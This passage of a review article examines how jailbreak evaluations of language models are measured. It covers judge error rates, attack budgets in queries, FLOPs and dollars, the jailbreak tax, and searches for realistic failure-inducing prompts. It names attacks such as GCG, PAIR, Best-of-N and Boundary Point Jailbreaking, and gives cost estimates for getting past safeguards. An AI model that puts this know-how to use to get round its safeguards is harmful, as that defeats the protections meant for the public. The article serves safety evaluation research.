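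Some of the answers counted in the 83% may also be nonsense that the judge mistook for harm. Chouldechova and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 2.0. Beyer and colleagues found in their sampling experiments that attack success on a newer Llama model peaked at a temperature near 1.0 and fell sharply above it, as the answers became incoherent.

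### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate, that does not show the new treatment is better. A comparison of ASRs is sound if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the tests measure those quantities accurately, which they call measurement validity. Evaluators therefore have to state what counts as success, what kinds of requests the test set represents and what the attacker may do.

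A poor choice of requests can make a test's results misleading. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Its developers reported success rates above 80% on two GPT models for prompts about political activities, and concluded that OpenAI's ban on such uses was failing. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against OpenAI's policy. They judged that only one would clearly break the policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were harmless.

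Allowing two attacks the same number of answers from the model removes one source of unfairness in comparing them, and can reverse the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on Vicuna with 50 requests. An attack that rewrites the request could use up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64% of requests. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional story, could use one answer and succeeded on 32%. When each attack could use up to five answers, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

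Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Giving both attacks the same number of answers also doesn't equalize their compute, because the rewriting attack makes extra calls to a model to revise and check its prompts.

Sometimes the difference between two success rates is noise. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. Small technical choices add further variation. When the researchers ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the code, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. A ten-point improvement over another paper's figure may therefore come only from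 a technical difference, such as the chat template.

They advise researchers to fix either the attacker's budget or the success rate and compare the other. They also concede that small test sets use few resources and can be good enough when the difference is large. Even with only 100 requests, a gap like the one between 11% and 52% in the table above is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### How judge errors add up

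Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers, which sounds like a good judge. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 100 harmless answers is

1 − 0.977^100 ≈ 90%

An attack that makes 100 attempts at each request would then have an ASR of about 90% against a model that never gave a harmful answer. In practice, the judge's errors tend to cluster on certain requests, which would lower this figure. But optimization can make the problem worse by steering the attack toward answers that the judge wrongly labels harmful, since these earn the same reward as answers that are harmful.

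*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in five attack methods on four open models, using 6,642 answers labelled by people. In one comparison, Best-of-N, the random-sampling attack, had the highest success rate of all the methods before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The study calls this "implicit judge hacking" because the attack isn't designed to fool the judge but produces so many answers that some of them do. Attacks that use the judge's score to choose their next prompt risk fooling it more directly. People did not find the outputs more harmful as the searches went on.

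The study also reports that four common judges did little better than chance. However, the human labellers saw only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out obvious refusals. A judge that is near chance on these answers could still be accurate on ordinary ones. But the flagged answers are the ones that matter in an attack search, because the search stops at a flagged answer or builds on it.

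Two judges can give the same attack very different success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. Its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight, according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, according to a language model with a detailed scoring guide. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, the model had only translated the request, so the answer contained neither a refusal nor any help.

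The language model was not always the stricter judge. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave DeepInception a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%. The classifier gave the translation attack 62.7%. Without reliable human labels, each judge's error rate is unknown.

Using one judge for every model doesn't make a comparison fair either. With one answer per request,

reported ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

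where a is the true success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it has t = 76% and f = 16% on one model, it reports 46%. If it has t = 90% and f = 30% on the other, it reports 60%. The models are equally safe, but one seems much safer. Something similar has happened in practice: Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for harm, although they rarely made this mistake with other models.

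### Checking the judge

The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the answers. Beyer and colleagues, in their critique of safety evaluations, recommend checking about 100 by hand for each new attack or defence. The sample should include answers that the judge marked as harmless, because any harmful answers it missed will be among them.

With human labels, an evaluator can estimate a judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and its recall, the share of harmful answers that it flags. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both on 596 labelled answers. HarmBench's classifier had 83.5% precision and 97.4% recall. Three small chat models used as judges had only 6% to 65% recall, so they would make most attacks look weaker than they are. Larger judges or better instructions might do better.

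Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision to remove false alarms. This is a useful warning but a poor general correction, because precision depends on the share of answers that are actually harmful. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If only 5% of an attack's answers were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 83.5% to about 24%. The evaluator therefore has to measure precision on answers from the attack and model being tested.

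An attack is more likely to have really succeeded if the request has several flagged answers. If 20% of flagged answers are truly harmful, the chance that at least one of ten independent flagged answers is truly harmful is 89%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Evaluators can also keep the final judge out of the search. Nguyen and colleagues advise this but admit they couldn't fully do it themselves. The language model that graded their final answers had also written the prompts for one persuasion-based attack. On Vicuna, it gave that attack a success rate of 100%, while the classifier gave it 18%. The model may have favoured its own work, a possibility that a separate judge would have ruled out. Using a panel of judges helps less than it might seem, because on some requests the four judges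 in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

A rubric, or written scoring guide, makes a judge look at more than whether the model refused. The one Nguyen and colleagues used comes from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for jailbreaks. It gives a refusal zero, and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c):

score = (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

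An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625 and counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5. The rubric filters out mistranslations and gibberish, but wrong instructions that are confidently worded can still get the maximum score.

Finally, the evaluator can send the winning prompt again and have the new answers judged. If the original success was a random judging error, it probably won't recur. Someone still has to read the answers, because a prompt that reliably produces text the judge misclassifies will pass this check. A prompt that fails the check may still have produced a real but rare harmful answer, as often happens with Best-of-N. The new answers show how reliable the attack is, but a harmful answer the model has already given still counts.

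### Whether the answer would help anyone

The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count a useless attempt to comply as harmful, as HarmBench does, so a success of this kind is weak evidence of danger. In their sampling experiments, Beyer and colleagues found that Greedy Coordinate Gradient mostly made refusals rarer and did not make the answers that complied more harmful.

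It is hard to measure how good a harmful answer is. A grader may need weapons expertise to spot the mistakes, and nobody can safely try out the instructions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama models to refuse questions on biology or maths, then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs, so that the model's safety training made it refuse.

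They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of its accuracy that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it:

jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) ÷ A₀

A₀ is the original model's accuracy, and A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. On school-level maths problems, PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request, reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 94% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Showing the model many examples of answered questions reduced its accuracy very little. Rewriting may lose details that the model needs, whereas examples leave the question unchanged.

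The tax was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak got past the refusal. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related method got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion, which suggests that better models would not make jailbreaks more useful.

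Newer evidence suggests the opposite. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Anthropic models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them hid the request in a cipher. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, to imitate an attacker who wants good answers.

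Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Haiku lost more partly because it often couldn't decode the ciphers. Accuracy fell more on questions that require reasoning than on those that require recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on a test of biological knowledge.

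Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that had defeated Anthropic's classifiers, caused the smallest loss of accuracy, only about 2% on Opus 4.6. On the three models that these classifiers protect, 92% to 100% of its attempts with 25 harmful biology prompts got past the classifiers. Prompts that evaded the classifiers more successfully didn't produce worse answers.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and colleagues applied fixed templates, so they did not test PAIR, which had the highest tax in the earlier study. They also calculated accuracy over all questions, including any the model refused, whereas Nikolić and colleagues counted only the answered ones, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the newer study is better evidence about current risks, because it used stronger models and jailbreaks from real attempts to defeat safeguards.

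The study is also limited because it covers a single family of models, most of its jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and harmless multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for help with a weapon. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a non-refusing version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume a jailbroken model is less capable unless they have tested that model with that jailbreak on that kind of task.

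Even a correct answer may add little to what someone could find in a library. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that red teaming usually stops as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a person could use it. They want experiments that compare people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Uplift is the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it. If people complete 10% of a task's steps without the model and 30% with it, the uplift is 3. Such experiments take months and have to use harmless substitute tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts.

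## How much compute, money and time to give the attacker

After defining success, evaluators must decide how large a budget to give the attacker. Security researchers usually allow a very large one, as Nasr and colleagues do. A defence that survives it should also survive attackers with smaller budgets, so evaluators don't have to guess what resources real attackers have. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure the cost of breaking a model, which security engineers call the work factor, because real attackers stop when an attack costs more than it is worth to them.

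In their example, two models are asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times, then complies. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models a 100% attack success rate, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. The example is convincing up to a point, but a script might make ten attempts in a few seconds. The price of an attack is a useful measure only if it is high enough to deter some attackers and includes what they actually pay.

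### Counting computation

The number of queries is a poor measure of effort, since one step of a gradient search takes far more computation than one rewritten prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL of them to process L tokens. They compared three attacks: ready-made jailbreak templates picked at random, PAIR (in which a second model rewrites the prompt) and Greedy Coordinate Gradient. One step of each costs:

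Templates = 2 × N(target) × L(answer) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge)

PAIR = the cost of a template step + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker)

Gradient = the cost of a template step + (128 + 3) × 2 × N(target) × L(prompt)

Each N is the size of the model in question, and each L is the number of tokens it handles. The gradient attack tests 128 candidate suffixes per step, and computing the gradient costs about as much as three more tests. For a target with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, the search part of one step comes to

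131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 183 trillion FLOPs, or 183 TFLOPs

The same model needs only about 3.5 TFLOPs to write an answer of 250 tokens.

The published totals for the low-compute attacks don't quite fit these formulas. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, so one verdict should take 32 TFLOPs. Yet the template attack reportedly broke half of the requests on the smallest model with an average of only 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge's stated input length may be wrong, or the totals may leave out some of the judge's compute.

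To show how risk grows with effort, Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of requests broken against the average computation spent per request as the limit on steps rises from one to ten. They summarise the curve by the "compute to 50% risk", the average computation at the first limit where at least half of the requests have been broken. Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs, and an attack breaks 30% of requests on the first step and 55% by the second. Only the 70% of requests not broken on the first step need a second, so the compute to 50% risk is 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 TFLOPs.

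The curves can give opposite verdicts on the same safety training. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-4B has a version called SafeRL, which has had extra safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked both with 200 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Broken in ten steps, Qwen3-4B | Broken in ten steps, SafeRL | TFLOPs to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | TFLOPs to 50% risk, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |
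| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The extra training helped against PAIR but made the gradient attack nearly twice as successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because SafeRL learned from attacks in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds strings unlike anything in that training. An evaluator who ran only the gradient attack would have judged the original Qwen3-4B safer, while one who ran only PAIR or only the templates would have chosen SafeRL.

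Larger models also look better protected on this measure than they are. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the half-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation, however well the model resists. The template attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the larger model and 99% of requests to the smaller one.

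Ten steps is also very few. At 128 candidates a step, the gradient attack tested 1,280 suffixes per request, while Zou and colleagues' original version tested 256,000. "Not reached" therefore means only that fewer than half of the requests broke within ten steps. The gradient runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, which is at most three minutes per request, or 10 cents if the card rents for $2 an hour. Raising the compute needed for a template attack from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs will not deter attackers.

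### Forecasting a larger budget

Evaluators can rarely afford as many attempts as a patient attacker, so several groups have tried to forecast the success rate of a long attack from a short one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that some requests are much harder to break than others. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If n attempts have been made at each request, the forecast for a larger number N is

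ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

The exponent α comes from the pattern of successes in the short test. It is small when many requests are nearly unbreakable. Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts at each. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is then 84% if α is 0.4, but 68% if α is 0.1. In Feng and colleagues' tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

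They also found that the attack that does better on the first attempt isn't always better later. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better than random changes to the text when each had one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. An evaluator who picks an attack by its success on the first attempt may therefore pick the wrong one for a test that allows many attempts.

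*Escaping Alignment* disputes the fixed exponent. In its experiments, the exponent rose with the budget, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. If that holds generally, forecasts with a fixed exponent will tend to overstate a model's safety under a long attack. The study fitted a five-number formula to tests with up to 100 altered versions of each request, then forecast the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 versions. On two small Qwen models, its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

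The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the accuracy of the judge. In a blind check of 500 answers from one of the models, people found that 14% of the answers flagged by the study's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's classifier. The formula's forecasts were about equally accurate with either judge's labels, so the shape of the curve seems more reliable than its height. The study covers only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of its alterations added noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt, which users of a hosted model cannot do.

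One of its results is that which of two models is safer can depend on the attack budget, even when their average resistance is the same. If one model is about equally resistant to every request and the other is weak on some and very strong on others, the uneven model breaks more often in a short attack and less often in a long one. An evaluator who compares models at a single budget therefore has to state that budget.

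### When the attacker is a better model

A more capable attacker achieves more with the same number of attempts. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They used four attacks in which one model writes prompts to persuade another to comply, and allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They first removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the attackers would not refuse the task.

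An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success against a given target fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that human red teamers, whose abilities stay about the same, will become less effective against future models, while better open models will make existing systems easier to break.

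The second half of that forecast is easier to believe than the first. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, and the researchers left them out when fitting the curve for targets. Davies reports only a weak link between capability and resistance when people attack. Yin and colleagues also succeeded with a 4-billion-parameter attacker, which shows that specialised training can make up for an attacker's lack of general ability.

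A budget of "25 attempts" means little unless the evaluator also names the attacking model. When someone releases a better attacker, the same target model can become easier to break.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses an attacker's effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test behind it, which FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own. The others strengthen an attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer.

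The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer put together 500 more from techniques that tend to work. They ran all 1,500 against each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 harmful requests, half of them technical questions reviewed by outside experts and half plainly malicious ones.

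Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination had to pass three stages in each domain. It first had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others. Those that passed both stages were run on all 72 requests, and any that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. Timm and colleagues checked the judges against 600 answers labelled by their red team. Reviewers then re-examined every disagreement without seeing the earlier verdicts. The judges' verdicts matched the final labels for 89.0% of the answers. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

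Those misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it sounds. If the error rates are the same for every combination, one that truly works on a share a of requests will have a measured success rate of

0.764 × a + 0.023 × (1 − a)

This reaches 75% only when a is about 98%. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would average 67% and usually fail the test. That may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four main models. A biology jailbreak can still pass, though, since ten of the expert's combinations did on the older Grok 4.3.

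Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting each combination once even if it worked in several domains. The expert's set had half as many combinations but produced 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

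### How the cost formula works

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries the combinations in random order, testing each on 8 requests and dropping it if it works on fewer than half. If a combination survives, the attacker runs a longer test to check that it works on at least 75% of requests in general, and stops at the first one that passes.

The length of that confirmation test comes from a standard calculation. The attacker accepts a 5% risk of passing a jailbreak that works exactly 75% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that works 85% of the time. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, and the gap between the two success rates is 0.10, so the number of requests needed is

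[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is then

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the average chance that a combination survives the first 8 requests, V is the number of combinations, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for near-duplicates. In an invented example, an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of combinations survive the first test, 20 out of 1,000 would pass both, and R is 2. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination and needs 100 combinations after the correction, for a total of 1,750 attempts, or $35.

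R reflects how many techniques the successful combinations share. The overlap between two combinations is the number of techniques they have in common divided by the number that either uses, ignoring any that every combination contains. For ten equally good jailbreaks, R is 1 if they share nothing and 10 if they are identical. If every pair has an overlap of one half, it is

(10 + 90 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 5.5

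Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten separate weaknesses is more exposed than one with a single weakness in ten versions. That is sensible, and a developer could probably fix the single weakness more easily. But an attacker who draws from the list at random finds a working jailbreak equally fast in both cases, because the speed depends only on how many combinations work. For that attacker, the correction makes the price too high.

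If no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3, using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5%, so they can be 95% confident that the true share is lower. Setting W to 3 gives their bound of about $14,200.

It is a bound on the average an attacker would have to spend, although they describe it as the least. If the true share were right at the limit, someone who spent a tenth of the money would still have nearly a 10% chance of success. The bound is also identical for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology results for the two weaker models. It depends on the size of the test, so it can't be used to tell which of these is the hardest to break.

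### Why the published prices differ

The report's headline prices are $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its table for the imagined attacker has higher figures in every domain:

| Model | Headline | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

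The headline figure is the money FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each imply total spending of about $3,700. The domain figures come from the formula, which adds the longer confirmation test and the correction for near-duplicates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also gives an average of $24 for Grok in cyber alone, where the table has $206. This average can be lower than the overall $58 because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts in each of them but only once in the total.

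The announcement overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions. If the attacker skips the first test and gives every combination the full 103 requests, the median price across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. But Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much better supported than any single price.

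These prices don't include attacks that adapt to the target's answers. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them for so many combinations and requests would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the best-protected models. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* The $14,200 figure therefore can't be used to estimate the cost of an adaptive search. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search from February 2026, needed only a few hundred dollars' worth of queries to defeat earlier safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI.

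### Development costs and running costs

Those few hundred dollars covered only running the attack, which had taken months to develop. The leaderboard's prices also leave out development work, since they assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's collection of techniques and the software to combine them. They leave out the red teamer's skill too. Someone with the red teamer's list would need to try only one or two combinations on Grok to find a universal jailbreak, but writing the list took experience. The UK AI Security Institute's expert hours measure some of this work, but not the years of practice behind it.

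If an attack costs D to develop and r to run, and n people use it, the average cost per person is

D ÷ n + r

Suppose an attack takes $50,000 worth of work to develop and costs $1 per use. A lone attacker who uses it once pays $50,001. If a thousand people split the development cost and use it once each, each pays $51. People who copy it from a public post pay only $1 per use. *Security Stress Test* describes an example of this last case, a public DeepSeek jailbreak.

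Most published measures of cost cover only r. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over a conversation, defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average budget used per request divided by the attack success rate. If an attack uses an average of 20 queries per request and succeeds on 40% of requests, each success takes 50 queries. If a success against the undefended model takes 5 queries, the defence has increased the number of queries per success tenfold. This measure helps compare defences, but it leaves out the time spent inventing the attack.

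The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed a scale that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Because the scale treats ease of use as a separate factor, a jailbreak that was very hard to find can still be graded as severe if anyone can paste it into a chat window.

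This split resolves part of the disagreement about budgets. The evaluator should set a generous budget for developing an attack, because one skilled attacker may do that work for everybody else. A realistic limit makes more sense for running the attack, since everyone who uses it has to bear those costs. An evaluator who caps only the total will tend to miss the attacks most likely to spread, which take a lot of resources to develop but few to repeat.

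Account bans can raise an attacker's costs, and an estimate based only on token prices leaves this out. If a search needs 10,000 suspicious queries and the developer closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 200 accounts. At $20 per account, that adds $4,000 to the cost of the queries. Bans only work if the developer notices the queries, and they don't protect open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own machines.

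Repairs have a similar effect on n. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. In the $50,000 example, a developer who fixes the flaw after ten people have used it raises the cost per person from $51 to $5,001. A test that stops at the first success would give this developer the same score as a slower one, because the safeguard was no harder to break initially.

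## What a found failure and a failed search each show

When a search uses up its budget, the evaluator has either an input that makes the model fail or a log of attempts that didn't work. Both are easy to misread. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can find failures too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures, because it searched the wrong kind of input or never reached the worst one.

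### Whether anyone will meet the failure

A found failure proves that a harmful input exists. For misuse that is almost enough, since an attacker can run the same search or copy the result. An accident also requires someone to send the input without meaning any harm. If a model answers N queries a day, the expected number of accidents from an input x is

N × P(a query is x) × P(harmful output | x)

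The second factor is practically zero for a 20-token gibberish suffix, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10^89 strings of that length.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to prompt optimization in general. They consider optimized prompts too narrow, because their exact wording is unlikely to appear even in a very large deployment, and fixed test sets too weak to catch rare failures.

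The objection holds for accidents, but a strange prompt can still reveal a wider problem. Ball and colleagues found that gibberish suffixes work by weakening refusal in general, and some ordinary text may do the same. The evaluator needs a different search to find that text.

### Searching for inputs people might send

One approach is to reward the attacker for natural prompts as well as harmful results. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, borrowed the idea from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use to find likely failures of self-driving cars and robots. Their attacker model continues an ordinary Reddit conversation, the target model continues from there, and the attacker earns

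reward = α × U(output) + ζ × U(prompt and output together) + γ × log p(prompt) ÷ length

U is the probability that Meta's Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, classifies the text as unsafe. p(prompt) is the probability that the target model would have generated the attacker's text at that point. The logarithm of p(prompt) is negative, so improbable text lowers the reward, and γ controls the size of this penalty.

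On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 5.1 times as often as earlier methods, and its prompts were 2.1 times as likely. Across four small models, the attacker got unsafe text from the models 22% to 75.8% of the time. But the targets were base models without chat or safety training, and the same filter supplied both the reward and the final grades.

"Likely" also means likely according to the model, not common among users. If each token in a 20-token prompt has a one in ten chance of following the text before it, the prompt reads naturally, but the chance of that exact text is 10^−20. The formula divides by length, so it measures how natural a prompt sounds rather than how often anyone will send it.

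The non-profit research lab Transluce trains "investigator" models, which take a description of a behaviour and write prompts to bring it out. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first sent the target model many prompts, recorded its answers, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its answer. They then trained the investigator to prefer prompts that made the target more likely to give a wanted answer. In later rounds they penalised strategies the investigator had already found, because otherwise it mostly learned to ask the target to repeat the answer.

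With 25 prompts per request, the investigator got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a test set. The same prompts got the larger Llama 3.3 70B to comply with 98% of the requests. The investigator also got the 8B model to endorse a given misconception 85% of the time and to show a given symptom from a psychiatric manual 81% of the time.

These prompts are readable, but some are hardly innocent, since several of the published jailbreaks tell the model to play a criminal. Ordinary users are more likely to trigger the misconceptions by accident. For example, a question about the cues matadors use got an answer that repeated the myth that bulls react to the colour of the cape.

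A later Transluce project, which 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* summarises, looked for behaviours so rare that an investigator would almost never see one and so would have nothing to learn from. Transluce's solution is the propensity bound. A second model, the proposal, shows the behaviour often, and the calculation corrects for how much less likely the target is to give the same response. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) uses this bound as a training reward. In the simplest case, where every response from the proposal shows the behaviour,

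log P(behaviour | x) ≥ the mean, over proposal responses y, of log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

Here p is the target's probability of giving response y, and q is the proposal's. If there are two bad responses, which the target gives with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.025%, and the proposal gives each half the time, the bound is 0.1% and the true probability is 0.125%. The investigator can now tell that one prompt is better than another at eliciting bad responses, even if the target has never given a bad response to it.

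With this method, Transluce found open models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. The finding is serious, but Schwettmann acknowledges in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, that these techniques don't show how likely such situations are in real use. Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate that likelihood.

Rahn and colleagues changed the search to optimize a category of queries, described in plain language. A separate model then writes typical queries within that category. According to Anthropic, the models that write categories and queries learned from public collections of real queries. The search optimizes only the choice of category, so the individual queries stay realistic.

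In one category, users asked Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years, and some answers had AI ruling humanity. In another, users asked GPT-4.1-Mini for lists of prison survival items, and some lists included illegal weapons.

A category makes the accident formula usable:

N × P(a query is in the category) × P(violation | category)

If one query in 10,000 falls in the category and 5% of those produce a violation, a model that answers a million queries a day will produce about five violations a day. This estimate depends on the category's share of real traffic, which developers can measure much more easily than outsiders.

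### Why a search comes back empty

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues also tried their investigator's prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13 of the 50 requests (26%) succeeded. When they repeated the test with an investigator that had started from a different set of conversations, made entirely by language models, none succeeded. An evaluator who had run only the second test would have reported no failures.

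A safe model is therefore only one of the possible explanations for an empty search:

| Possible explanation | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer is weak | Run more steps, start again from different points, and test it on a model with a known flaw | Success is still rising at the end, or the search misses the known flaw |
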